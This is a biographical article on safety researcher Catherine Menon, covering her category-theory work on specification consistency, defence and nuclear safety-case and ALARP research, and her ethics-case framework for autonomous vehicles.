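# Catherine Menon: career and work on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems

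## Education, present post and the basic ideas of her field

Catherine Menon is a principal lecturer at the University of Hertfordshire in England. She studies the safety and ethics of robots and other autonomous systems, which are machines that make operating decisions without direct human control. She previously worked on safety-critical systems for defence and nuclear power at the University of York and the safety consultancy Adelard. A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people. She trained as a mathematician and is also a novelist.

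### Post and committee work

The source for her current title is Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 110*, a podcast interview from February 2025. An undated project page, *Scoping an industry safety standard for robots in health and social care*, lists her one grade lower, as a senior lecturer in software engineering. Hertfordshire lists her in its School of Physics, Engineering and Computer Science.

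According to the University of Hertfordshire, Menon is interested in how requirements for safety, security, ethics and trust interact when the public uses an AI system, and especially in how good technical design can reduce ethical hazards. An ethical hazard is an event, property or feature of a system that could lead to ethical harm. In the university's *Explore our AI and Robotics research*, she calls herself a "pro explainer of AI" rather than "pro AI". She argues for explanation partly on safety grounds and partly because, if nobody documents and explains how a system makes its choices, only the early adopters, who already trust the technology, will benefit much from it.

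Much of Menon's work outside the university is on standards. She sits on two committees of BSI, the British national standards body: AMT/10 and AMT/10/1. Through them she contributes to the UK's work on ISO/TC 299, the International Organization for Standardization's robotics committee, and to BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. In March 2023, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) replaced the guide's first edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), with changes meant to help users identify ethical risks.

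BS 8611 uses a wider idea of harm than ordinary safety standards do. BSI counts psychological, social and physical hazards as ethical hazards. A robot arm that can crush a hand therefore presents an ethical hazard as well as a physical one, and a care robot that humiliates its user may fall within the guide even if it passes every physical test. BSI describes BS 8611 as guidance, so Hertfordshire's research page overstates the case, at least for BS 8611, when it says that all UK developers working on AI and autonomous technology must follow the committee's standards.

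She is also a member of the P7009 working group of IEEE, an international association of engineers. The group works on fail-safe design, which aims to make a machine enter a harmless state when something in it breaks. IEEE published the group's standard in July 2024 as IEEE 7009-2024, seven years after authorising the project (IEEE, 2024), though Hertfordshire still describes it as under development. The standard sets out methods and tools for building fail-safe mechanisms into autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. In November 2024 IEEE approved a further project by the same group.

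The last of these documents is a code of practice on cyber security and safety, written by a technical committee of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) to which Menon belonged. Piggin and German (2017) made the case for it in *IET Safety and Security Code of Practice Brief*, on behalf of the institution's cyber security and functional safety networks, which wanted one document to cover both subjects through the whole life of a system. The IET published the code on 30 October 2020. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which contributed to the text, says in *Code of Practice for Cyber Security and Safety in Engineering* (2020) that the code's principles should get safety and security teams to work together against cyber attacks.

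Menon is also a founding member of a working group on the safety of autonomous systems within the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a UK professional network.

### A doctorate in category theory

Menon received her doctorate from the University of Adelaide in 2007. Her literary agency, RCW, describes it in *Catherine Menon* as a PhD in pure mathematics, while Adelaide lists the thesis under its School of Computer Science. Both descriptions make sense because the thesis applied category theory, a branch of pure mathematics, to a problem from computer science.

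A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing. The objects may be sets, shapes or, in Menon's case, descriptions of machines, and category theory studies them through the arrows that connect them. Menon says in Spalding-Mulcock's *Interview With Catherine Menon* that even other mathematicians often call the field "abstract nonsense", and that its practitioners mostly work without numbers.

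Her Adelaide papers of 2003 and 2004 concern Rosetta, a language in which engineers specify what a system must do and what limits it must respect. A Rosetta specification consists of facets, each of which describes the system from one point of view. A facet contains a signature, which names variables, functions and operators, and a set of terms that constrain them. Each facet also extends a domain, a special facet that fixes the model of computation, for instance whether the system moves from state to state or responds to events.

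One facet for a stairlift, the powered chair that carries a person up the stairs at home, might require the chair to climb at 0.1 metres a second with a 120-kilogram rider. Another might cap the motor's output at 60 watts and state how power depends on weight, slope and speed. Each looks reasonable by itself, but raising that rider at that speed on a 40-degree staircase takes about 76 watts, before friction and the weight of the chair, so no stairlift can satisfy both. To catch such a conflict on paper, engineers need an exact account of what a facet means and what happens when two facets combine.

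Kong, Alexander and Menon (2003), in *Defining a Formal Coalgebraic Semantics for The Rosetta Specification Language*, gave one such account using coalgebras. A coalgebra is a set of states X together with a function that takes each state to whatever an observer can see of the next step. In the simplest case the function has the form X → A × X, which means that from each state the system emits a value from the set A and moves to a new state. A system started in state x₀ produces an endless list of outputs (a₀, a₁, a₂, …), which is the behaviour of x₀. Two systems count as equivalent if they produce the same behaviour, even if their internal workings differ completely. This suits machines that run continuously and react to their surroundings. Kong and colleagues assumed that every facet was consistent and noted that their theory does not hold for inconsistent ones.

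Menon, Lakos and Kong (2004) took the algebraic approach in *Towards a semantic basis for Rosetta*. They treated a specification as a theory, which in logic means a vocabulary plus axioms, and the components that satisfy the specification as the algebras that satisfy the theory. All the legal specifications in a language are then the objects of a category. An arrow from one specification to another can be thought of as a translation of the first vocabulary into the second under which the first specification's constraints still hold.

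They modelled the extension and interaction of specifications by colimits, which are category theory's general way of gluing objects together. The simplest useful case is the pushout. Suppose specifications A and B share a part S, with arrows i: S → A and j: S → B. Their pushout is a specification P with arrows a: A → P and b: B → P such that a∘i = b∘j, so both routes from S to P give the same result. For any other specification Q with arrows a′: A → Q and b′: B → Q that agree on S in the same way, there must also be exactly one arrow u: P → Q such that u∘a = a′ and u∘b = b′. P therefore contains everything in A and B, identifies what they have in common, and adds nothing else. For the stairlift, S contains the words "speed" and "load", and P is the joint specification in which both facets refer to the same speed and the same load. P exists, but its axioms contradict one another, so no real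 chair satisfies them.

Such a construction depends on when two specifications count as the same. Menon and colleagues considered equivalence of behaviour, as well as notions of equivalence that disregard the particular axioms or signature. They also sketched how a specification might hide some of its information, and expected the approach to work for other languages that describe a system from several viewpoints.

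Menon's 2007 thesis, *A category theoretic approach to inconsistencies in modular system specification*, deals with specifications whose parts conflict, a case the 2003 paper had set aside. She built the Categorical Consistency Framework, which represents an inconsistency separately from implementation details. With it she classified the inconsistencies common in modular systems, proposed measures of their severity and discussed ways to resolve them. She also introduced degrees of consistency, which engineers can use to examine how well a system recovers from failure.

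A database view shows part of a database, such as a phone list drawn from full staff records. If someone edits the phone list, the staff records have to change as well, and more than one change may fit the edit. In *Inconsistency management and view updates*, Menon, Johnson and Lakos extended this problem to systems made of components, where the task is to find which histories of the whole system are compatible with the behaviour of one part. An engineer who sees only that the stairlift's motor stopped for five seconds and then restarted faces the same problem. The rider may have let go of the button, or a sensor may have tripped, and each explanation implies a different history for the rest of the machine.

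Menon also holds an MA in creative writing from City University and has published a story collection, *Subjunctive Moods* (2018), and a novel, *Fragile Monsters* (2021). She told Spalding-Mulcock that constructing a proof has "exactly the same 'feel' to it as writing a story", and she later used creative writing as one of the methods in her research on robots.

### Hazards, safety cases and ALARP

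The stairlift is also an example of what safety engineers call a safety-critical system, because a fault in it can throw an elderly person down the stairs.

A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, such as a stairlift continuing to move while something blocks its rail. The accident is what may follow, such as a broken ankle, and the cause is whatever brought the condition about, perhaps a worn sensor under the footrest. The hazard can occur many times without hurting anyone, for example if the obstacle is a slipper. Engineers therefore assign each hazard a risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be.

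The maker explains why it thinks the chair is safe in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument starts with a main claim, for example that the stairlift is acceptably safe for carrying one seated adult on an indoor staircase. It divides this into smaller claims, one of which might be that the chair stops before it can trap a foot. Test results, calculations and inspection records support these claims. The safety case covers only the stated use and environment. If the owner bolts the same chair to the garden steps, rain may get into the sensor, and the old safety case does not address that risk.

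Assurance is the degree of justified confidence in that argument and its evidence. Suppose two manufacturers claim that their chairs stop in time. One has run ten thousand trials with shoes, walking sticks and a stuffed cat on a dozen different staircases, while the other has run twenty trials with a wooden block. The chairs may be equally safe, but the first manufacturer has far better grounds for its claim, and a regulator or buyer has only those grounds to go on because they cannot see the true risk directly. More testing can therefore raise assurance without making the chair any safer. If a design change does make the chair safer, assurance can still be low until somebody tests it.

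The UK test of whether something is safe enough is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires those responsible to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose that fitting a second footrest sensor to ten thousand stairlifts would prevent one serious injury over their lifetime, and that society values preventing that injury at £200,000. At £15 a chair, the sensors cost £150,000 and the maker should fit them. At £30 a chair, they cost £300,000, which is more than the benefit but hardly grossly more, so the maker would still struggle to justify leaving them out. At £600 a chair, they cost £6 million, thirty times the benefit, and the maker can reasonably decline. The word "grossly" weights the test towards spending on safety. Applying the test still takes judgement, because it sets no ratio at which a cost becomes gross and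 somebody must first put a price on an injury.

### Shared processors and security

Two further strands of Menon's work at Hertfordshire use these ideas. The University of Hertfordshire lists at least four papers she wrote with Raimund Kirner between 2020 and 2022, most of them on mixed-criticality systems, in which tasks of very different importance share a computer. In a stairlift, one cheap processor might run both the code that stops the chair and the code that lights the battery display. When the processor falls behind, the scheduler (the program that decides which task runs next) has to delay the display code. *ATMP-CA* (2021) and *LBP-CA* (2022), both with Sajid Fadlelseed as first author, address this kind of problem with an approach called criticality arithmetic.

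The arithmetic comes from safety standards. Many of these assign each safety function an integrity level, a grade that sets how reliable the function must be and how rigorously engineers must develop it. Some standards allow two independent components of a lower grade to replace one component of a higher grade, which can save a lot of money. Menon, Saverio Iacovelli and Kirner presented the idea at a workshop in 2020 under the title *Using SIL Arithmetic to Design Safe and Secure Systems*, where SIL stands for safety integrity level. The method works only if the components are independent. Two footrest sensors that share a power supply, or run copies of the same faulty code, can fail at the same moment, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

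Menon has worked on security with Stilianos Vidalis. Their joint papers with Gaurav Sharma and others include a 2021 survey of attacks on the internet of things, the household and industrial devices that communicate over networks, and studies of threat agents, the people or groups who might mount an attack. The paper closest to her main interest is *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* (2022), which she and Vidalis wrote without other co-authors. Such conflicts arise easily, for example in the design of a stairlift. A safety engineer will want anybody in the house to be able to bring a stranded rider down at once by pressing one button on a wireless remote, but a security engineer will want the stairlift to ignore any remote whose identity it has not verified, because a prankster in the street could otherwise set it moving.

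## Defence and nuclear safety work at York and Adelard

By 2009 Menon was working at the University of York in the Software Systems Engineering Initiative (SSEI), a UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) research programme. The University of York (2008) announced the initiative on 6 March 2008 as a "virtual team" of companies and universities under BAE Systems, with a strong presence in York's computer science department. John McDermid, the department's head, had helped persuade the government that Britain needed a counterpart to the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, and he became the initiative's technical director. Menon wrote her York papers with McDermid and two other researchers there, Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly.

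She cannot have started her post in the initiative before that launch. Her known York papers date from 2009 and 2010, and by 2013 she was at Adelard.

### Goals in place of methods

Much of the York work concerned Defence Standard 00-56, the safety standard that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) applied to its contracts. Earlier MOD standards had prescribed which methods suppliers should use, but Issue 3, released in January 2005, did not. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* explains that Issue 3 called for suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases with explicit arguments and compelling evidence, which gave them more flexibility. Issue 4, published in 2007 as *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, clarified the text and removed the label "interim".

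A supplier meets a standard that prescribes methods by using all of them. When a standard sets goals instead, the supplier must choose what evidence to collect, and the customer must decide whether it is enough. Many projects had trouble with this, including the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter, where the MOD's project team struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe.

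Menon, McDermid and Hubbard (2009) noted in *Goal-based safety standards and COTS software selection* that the safety evidence for off-the-shelf software, if there is any, is sometimes of questionable quality and applicability. A company that wrote its software for offices, for example, has had little reason to keep the records a helicopter project would need.

It is still unclear whether safety standards work better when they set goals or when they prescribe methods. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether there was empirical evidence for preferring either approach and reached no definitive conclusion.

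### A framework for judging evidence

*Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* (Menon, Hawkins and McDermid, 2009), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in Brighton that February, proposed a way to judge sufficiency. It gave suppliers and customers a framework for assessing the assurance of claims and evidence, and a vocabulary for discussing that assurance.

The assurance of a claim depends first on the assurance of the claims that support it. It also depends on their scope, which is how much of the claim they address together, and on their independence, which is poor if one mistake could undermine several of them. User-defined importance lets the people judging the claim give some supporting claims more weight than others. Reinforcement is the extra confidence from having more than one claim address the same point.

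Three more factors apply to evidence. Replicability is whether someone else could obtain the same result, trustworthiness is whether the people and methods behind the result are credible, and coverage is how much of the relevant subject matter the evidence addresses.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier has evidence for seven of a function's ten modes. However good that evidence is, it does not directly support a claim about the other three. It would also be wrong to call a claim about the whole function 70 per cent assured, because the other three may be the modes in which an error would kill somebody. The supplier can either gather evidence on those modes or narrow the claim.

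The factors interact, as the paper's sample discussions show, so an assessor can easily count the same evidence twice. If the supplier tests four of the seven modes again, the new tests may reinforce the claim about those four. The evidence still covers only seven of the ten modes, so the assessor should not also credit the new tests with wider scope. If both rounds of tests used the same faulty equipment, the second round adds very little reinforcement.

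### As confident as reasonably practicable

The MOD had also asked the SSEI for practical guidance on how software could comply with the standard. Menon, Hawkins and McDermid completed the first issue, an interim Standard of Best Practice, in August 2009. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, described it the following year.

Its central idea is the assurance deficit, an uncertainty or lack of information that affects assurance. The missing evidence for the three modes would be one such deficit. Some deficits are almost inevitable, because nobody can collect all the information that might be relevant to a system's safety, so developers have to justify the ones they leave.

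Menon and colleagues first ask how much the affected claim matters to the whole argument. A claim about a voter, a component that compares the outputs of several units and chooses between them, may matter a great deal because the system relies on the voter to catch errors elsewhere. They then ask how far the missing information would raise confidence in the affected claim. The two answers together give the deficit's impact, which they use to sort deficits into three classes. An intolerable deficit has too great an impact to justify under any circumstances. A broadly acceptable deficit has a negligible impact and needs no more work. A deficit between the two is tolerable only if the cost of addressing it would be out of proportion to its impact.

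This follows the structure of ALARP, with confidence in place of risk reduction, so the overview paper calls the aim ACARP, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable". Testing the three remaining modes may also reveal counter-evidence, the standard's term for evidence that could undermine a previously accepted argument. If similar projects have found faults behind the same kind of gap, developers have a reason to treat the gap as serious.

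The guidance also set out what managers should do with such findings. When they review a safety argument, they can let development continue (with or without specified extra safety work), repeat some steps, or move the project into a "containment" phase. In that phase, they may add assurance tasks or ask the builders of the wider system to manage the risk. If these measures fail, they consider changing the software's planned operating conditions. The software cannot go forward for acceptance until they judge its safety argument acceptable.

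Each decision has a checklist. The safety argument must show that the software's safety requirements are valid, that the software satisfies them, and that engineers can trace them up to the hazards and down to the code. It must also show that the software has basic qualities such as freedom from divide-by-zero errors. Suppliers must show that they looked for counter-evidence.

The checklists leave a lot to judgement because they require "adequate" assurance and "sufficiently diverse" evidence without defining how much of either is enough. Menon and her co-authors accepted this because the same deficit may be broadly acceptable in one system and intolerable in another. They thought a formal cost-benefit analysis was possible in theory, but expected a qualitative assessment to be more useful in many cases.

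The guidance does not seem to have settled the matter for the MOD. In 2005 the ministry had declared its older software safety standard, 00-55, obsolete because it expected 00-56 to provide guidance on software. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), such guidance "proved elusive" despite a number of attempts, and the MOD decided to bring the old standard back. The Standard of Best Practice had been one such attempt. Later editions, including *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 2 Issue 6*, have also replaced Issue 4 of 00-56.

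Menon's other York paper of 2010, *Eliciting Software Safety Requirements in Complex Systems*, is about systems with several contractors. It recommends dividing the safety case into modules that match the system's structure, partly to make clear which contractor is responsible for each part of the safety analysis. Her work at Adelard exposed a difficulty with dividing up safety in this way.

### ALARP for each hazard and for the whole system

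At Adelard, Menon worked with Robin Bloomfield and Tim Clement. Adelard was developing a more formal way to build safety arguments from standard blocks, with funding from the British and Swedish nuclear industries. As part of this work, its staff had analysed real safety cases from several industries. These often argued that because the risk from each hazard was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the risk of the whole system was too, typically without justifying that step. In *Interpreting ALARP* (2013), Menon, Bloomfield and Clement showed that the step can fail.

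One of their examples is a submarine, where a measure against fire may increase the risk of drowning. Suppose the measure is to flood a burning compartment. A team responsible only for fire compares the cost of the flooding valves with the fall in fire risk and decides to fit them. A team responsible only for drowning takes the valves as given and does whatever is reasonably practicable about escape hatches. Both can truthfully report that their own risk is ALARP. A submarine with less flammable material might have put the crew at lower total risk for the same money, but neither team was responsible for considering that option.

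Hazards can also share a cause or compete for the same resource. An operator who can deal with any one alarm may be overwhelmed when four sound together, so four separate analyses that each rely on the operator's attention will all underestimate the risk.

Menon and colleagues also wrote the ALARP test as a formula. Suppose a chosen design has system risk R and cost Cp, and an alternative has risk R′ and cost Cq. "Design" here includes the way people build and operate the system. The chosen design is ALARP if there is no alternative for which

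R′ < R, and either Cq < Cp or (R − R′) / (Cp − Cq) < F.

The parties have agreed on F, a negative number that marks the point at which cost becomes grossly disproportionate. F is negative because a safer alternative usually costs more, which makes Cp − Cq negative.

In an invented example, the chosen design has risk 10 and cost 100, and the alternative has risk 6 and cost 120. The agreed threshold is 0.1 units of risk per unit of cost, so F = −0.1. The fraction is (10 − 6) / (100 − 120) = 4 / (−20) = −0.2. This is less than −0.1, so the chosen design is not ALARP. In other words, the alternative removes 0.2 units of risk for each extra unit of cost, which is twice the threshold. If the alternative cost 150, it would remove only 0.08 units of risk for each extra unit of cost, and the chosen design would pass the comparison.

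Taken literally, the formula divides by zero when the two designs cost the same, although the safer one should be preferred. A bigger practical limit is that engineers can compare only the designs they have thought of. The paper assumes that their shortlist contains an ALARP design but acknowledges that it may not.

Under the same threshold, assessing hazards one at a time can wrongly reject a measure that reduces several of them. For example, a software analysis tool might cost 30 units and remove one unit of risk from each of five hazards. For any single hazard, it removes about 0.03 units of risk per unit of cost, so five separate assessments would all reject it. For the whole system, it removes five units of risk for the same cost, or about 0.17 per unit, so the test would require the engineers to buy it.

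Contracts can produce the same result. The 2013 paper describes a military system in which one group is responsible for training and another for operations. More realistic training transfers risk, exposing people to more danger while they train and less when they carry out the manoeuvre for real. The training on its own is then no longer ALARP, because the trainers could reduce its risk by working only in daylight. If the two groups can see each other's risks, they can agree to the exchange and argue that the total risk is ALARP. But if each has to prove ALARP in isolation, a relatively common requirement in complex military procurement, each may push risk onto the other without knowing it. A modular safety case of the kind Menon had described at York therefore also needs somebody to be responsible for the total risk.

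### Two kinds of fairness

Several designs may pass the ALARP test but spread their total risk differently over hazards or groups of people. *Interpreting ALARP* names two ways to choose between them. One is fairness in improvement, where the aim is to reduce every risk by a similar absolute amount. The other is fairness in outcome, where the aim is to bring every risk to a similar level by working on the highest first.

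To continue the invented example, suppose that the original risk of 10 consists of 7 for group A and 3 for group B, and that the two risks are independent and can simply be added. For a cost of 120, the engineers can have either of two designs:

| Design | Risk to A | Risk to B | Total risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| Fairness in improvement | 5 | 1 | 6 | 120 |
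| Fairness in outcome | 3 | 3 | 6 | 120 |

The last two have the same total risk, so the ALARP test gives no basis for choosing between them. Under the first, both groups gain two units of safety, but A's risk goes from a little over twice B's to five times B's. Under the second, the groups end up with equal risk, but B gets no benefit from the money.

Menon and her co-authors thought that fairness in improvement might suit cases where one group has good reason to bear more risk. For example, society usually accepts a higher risk for workers at a nuclear plant than for the general public. They suggested fairness in outcome where one group bears a disproportionate share of the risk without justification, or where a few risks are particularly high. The law does not determine which to use, because it does not require anyone to look for another design with the same total risk. Menon later applied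 the two profiles to autonomous vehicles.

Dismantling a deteriorating reactor may be more dangerous this year than leaving it alone, but much safer over thirty years. The definitions of ALARP that the paper examined do not explicitly account for this difference over time.

The paper also returned to ACARP. Engineers can only estimate a risk, so they can spend money on reducing it or on making the estimate more certain. If they believe a risk lies between 4 and 12, more testing might show that it is no higher than 6, which could make an expensive modification unnecessary. But there was no consensus on whether an ALARP argument should use the worst case or the expected value, and the paper left that question for later research.

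### Programmable chips in nuclear plants

Menon's next known work at Adelard was for Energiforsk, a Swedish energy research company. In *Field Programmable Gate Arrays in safety related instrumentation and control applications*, Menon and Guerra (2015) considered whether Nordic nuclear plants could use a type of chip called a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) in their safety systems. Engineers connect an FPGA's logic blocks to perform a particular task, whereas an ordinary microprocessor runs its tasks as software, often on a shared operating system.

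The two authors found that engineers can give separate functions their own parts of an FPGA, which makes it easier to show that one does not interfere with another. But the functions still share a chip, so one hardware fault can stop them all. Other drawbacks were the nuclear industry's limited experience with FPGAs and the difficulty of justifying ready-made design blocks from outside suppliers. The authors concluded that the chips might have a role in modernising Swedish plants.

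The industry had hoped that FPGAs would be easier to license than microprocessors because they are simpler. In a follow-up report, *Verification and validation techniques for I&C applications in Nordic NPPs*, George, Guerra and Menon (2016) found only partial support for this. They examined what checks each technology would need to reach a similar level of assurance, comparing the requirements of international standards, the ways to confirm correct behaviour, and the typical weaknesses of each technology.

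An FPGA avoids some of the most persistent problems of microprocessors, such as uncertainty about what happens when one task interrupts another. But engineers design it with complex software tools, which introduce other problems. George and colleagues found few systemic differences between the checks that the two technologies require, though the detailed techniques need different expertise.

The first of these projects ran during 2014, so Menon's known work at Adelard extends from 2013 to 2016, though the exact dates of her post are unclear. The University of Hertfordshire mentions her earlier defence and nuclear work without naming an employer or a year, and the first project it lists for her began on 11 February 2019. There is no clear record of what she did between the 2016 report and that project, or between her last York papers in 2010 and *Interpreting ALARP*.

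## The Safety-Critical Systems Club and the ethics case for autonomous vehicles

By the end of October 2017, Menon was listing the University of Hertfordshire as her affiliation in her conference papers and working on the ethics of self-driving cars with Rob Alexander, a specialist in high-integrity systems at the University of York. Both belonged to a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC).

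### The club and its working group

The SCSC brings together engineers, academics, tool suppliers and regulators. It publishes books, runs seminars and holds an annual symposium, where Menon had presented some of her York work.

In *The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety*, Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2018) explained why the club had set up its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG). Uber, Waymo and Tesla were experimenting with autonomous cars, and DeepMind was developing diagnostic systems for hospitals. A Tesla crash in May 2016 had shown the public a danger of sharing control between a driver and a machine. In the group's terms of reference, *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group* (2018), Alexander also wrote that existing practices and standards did not deal adequately with such systems. Members planned to meet three or four times a year and write guidance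 for use in any sector.

The university repository White Rose Research Online (2025) lists Menon, a founding member of the group, as a co-author of the 2019 and 2020 editions of the group's main publication, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) names her as a contributor to the third edition. The group does not say who wrote which passages, so hers cannot be identified.

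### What the guidance asks of machine learning

In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules for a task from examples or trial and error, instead of developers writing them. This makes a safety case harder to write. A reviewer can read the requirements for conventional software, but in machine learning the training data largely replace those requirements, and nobody can tell from looking through a million photographs what the finished system will treat as a pedestrian.

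The 2022 edition has 44 objectives at three levels. Nineteen concern the computation, eleven the architecture around it, and fourteen the whole machine, or "platform".

The developers of a component that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images must first show where the training images came from and how they control changes to them, because an attacker who adds a few doctored pictures can plant a hidden fault. They should consider labels that people could reasonably dispute, such as whether someone walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. They must also protect against distribution shift, which occurs when the car meets conditions that differ from its training data, such as the first snow of winter.

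Next, they must measure performance in a way that suits the task. If only one image in a hundred contains a pedestrian, a detector that never reports one is 99 per cent accurate but useless. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how well an algorithm handles adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly so that it gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

At the architecture level, developers accept that the detector will sometimes be wrong and show that the rest of the car can tolerate its mistakes. At the platform level, they define acceptably safe behaviour for the whole car and verify it. They also show that the car makes only reasonable demands on people, which rules out relying on a passenger to stay alert for hours with nothing to do.

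Every objective applies to every system, although developers can offer less evidence for a less critical one. Like the York checklists, the guidance relies on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", which users must interpret and justify for themselves. A 2024 article, *The Safety of Autonomy*, lists the guidance among frameworks that generally lack objective criteria for compliance. Several projects had applied the objectives by 2022, but the group did not yet consider them "proven through use". Later guidance from the University of York recommends the 2022 edition as a complementary source.

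The first edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2019), covered only the computation level, and the second added the other two levels. The fourth and latest edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, is dated 2 February 2024, though the club's page for the *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still features the third.

### Why a lower death toll is not enough

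The group had decided to consider ethics only where it affects safety, and not to commit to any ethical system. Menon and Alexander worked within those limits, first setting out their argument in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2017). They extended it to medicine and defence in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018), which they wrote as a summary of the group's position on ethics.

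The usual argument for introducing self-driving cars early is that doing so would save more lives in total. Kalra and Groves, whom Menon and Alexander later cited, estimated that introducing the cars as soon as they were slightly safer than human drivers could prevent 500,000 more deaths over fifty years than a more cautious policy would.

Menon and Alexander objected that reducing total harm does not by itself justify moving risk onto other people. They imagined a vehicle that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Compulsory vaccination raises a similar problem because it reduces deaths overall but harms a small number of vulnerable people. They concluded that whoever transfers risk in this way must justify it explicitly, not that such transfers are always wrong.

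An invented example shows what the total can hide. Suppose that human drivers in some country kill 70 adults and 30 children a year, and that three designs of self-driving car would each halve the number of deaths:

| | Adults killed | Children killed | Total | Children's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Design X | 15 | 35 | 50 | 70% |
| Design Y | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
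| Design Z | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

Design Y meets fairness in improvement, because it saves 25 adults and 25 children. Design Z meets fairness in outcome, because it leaves both groups with the same number of deaths. Design X saves 55 adults but kills five more children than human drivers did, so it meets neither.

As in the earlier example, the ALARP test cannot distinguish between designs with the same total risk and cost. Menon and Alexander added that developers may increase one risk only if they reduce another by at least as much, but Design X easily meets that condition. Its maker would still have to explain why five more children should die each year so that 55 adults can live, and could not just cite the 50 lives saved overall.

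Designs Y and Z also need some justification, because Menon and Alexander were concerned about increases in a group's share of the risk as well as absolute increases. Under Design Y, the adults' share of deaths rises from 70 to 90 per cent. Under Design Z, the children's share rises from 30 to 50 per cent, even though fewer children die. A design that halved total deaths without changing the shares would result in the deaths of 35 adults and 15 children.

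This reveals an inconsistency in the 2018 paper. Menon and Alexander define fairness in improvement as a similar absolute reduction in every risk, as in Design Y. But they also associate it with a car that imitates human drivers and so keeps its risks in similar proportion to one another, as in the design that kills 35 and 15. A developer who adopted the profile would have to choose between the two meanings.

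The developer would also have to decide whether to compare the number of deaths in each group or the risk to each person. If the country has four times as many adults as children, Design Z leaves each child four times as likely to die as each adult. Equal risk per person would mean 40 adult deaths and 10 child deaths.

Real transfers of risk are often less obvious. Menon and Alexander took one example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which an autonomous car drives between a small car and a truck and keeps closer to the small car. This protects its passengers, since hitting a small car would hurt them less, but it puts the people in the small car at greater risk. Keeping closer to the truck might reduce the total harm, but the developers would have deliberately increased the risk to people in heavier vehicles.

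Consent is also a problem, because other road users may bear risks they never agreed to, and passengers cannot consent to the principles behind a car's behaviour if nobody has told them what those principles are. Menon and Alexander thought the public might reasonably expect more of developers than of drivers, because developers make the relevant decisions months or years before a crash, without a driver's stress or time pressure.

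### How an ethics case works

Menon and Alexander proposed an ethics case, a structured argument that a system's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its use. Developers would write it alongside the safety case, and each document would refer to the other. Menon and Alexander considered a safety case deficient if it left out the ethics behind its decisions about risk.

They distinguished between two kinds of ethics. Engineering ethics covers the conduct of the people who build the system, including their honesty, rigour and respect for the law. Implemented ethics governs the system's behaviour, such as how far a car protects its passengers when doing so endangers pedestrians. Conscientious engineers can still build a car that many people consider unethical. Professional codes largely agree about good conduct, but people may not agree about how a car should behave, and the answer may vary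 from country to country.

The 2018 paper adapts four principles from a later issue of Defence Standard 00-56, the standard Menon had worked on at York:

- P1: developers define the ethics requirements for the system's behaviour.
- P2: they preserve the intent of those requirements when they break them down into more detailed ones.
- P3: they satisfy the requirements.
- P4: they identify and mitigate any behaviour that conflicts with the requirements.

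The top claim, G0, is that the system's behaviour is ethically appropriate for its proposed context of use. Five sub-claims support it:

| Claim | What the developers must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | They defined and followed adequate engineering ethics throughout development | Training records, audits, policies and process documents |
| B1 | Their specification of the implemented ethics is adequate and complies with local legal, social and ethical norms | Laws, standards, earlier design decisions and records of public consultation, with reasons for any departure from current practice |
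| C1 | The intent of those ethics carries through into design requirements and decisions about risk | A design specification, a named risk profile and links to the safety case |
| D1 | The system behaves as the implemented ethics require | An analysis of the required behaviour, test results and a trace from each requirement to its tests |
| E1 | They have found conflicts between behaviour and ethics and mitigated them so far as is reasonably practicable | An analysis of the gaps and a record of the mitigations |

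Claims B1 to E1 correspond to principles P1 to P4 in order. Claim A1 has no matching principle. It is there because the other claims depend on records the engineers produce, which readers have less reason to trust if the engineers followed no professional code.

For Design Y, the maker might first state that adults and children should gain equally from the new cars. For B1, it would consult the public and check this aim against the law. For C1, it would choose fairness in improvement, say which meaning it intended, and show how the choice affected decisions such as how early the car brakes near a school. Tests and simulations would support D1 if they showed similar reductions for both groups. Under E1, the maker might find that the car was slow to recognise children in pushchairs at dusk. It would then have to fix the problem or show that doing so was not reasonably practicable.

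C1 is the most useful of the five claims because it turns a moral aim into something safety engineers can check. Choosing a risk profile also keeps the ethics case within the law, because developers must still reduce the total risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

E1 is harder to apply. Menon and Alexander argue that no system can be perfectly ethical, just as none can be perfectly safe, so they use a test similar to ALARP. Engineers can compare the cost of a brake with the number of injuries it prevents, but they have no agreed unit for the size of an ethical conflict, so it is difficult to say when the cost of removing one is excessive.

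### The 2019 article

In *A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Menon and Alexander (2019) returned to cars and presented a process for producing an "ethics assurance case" as part of the wider engineering lifecycle. The conference papers had mainly covered what such a case should contain.

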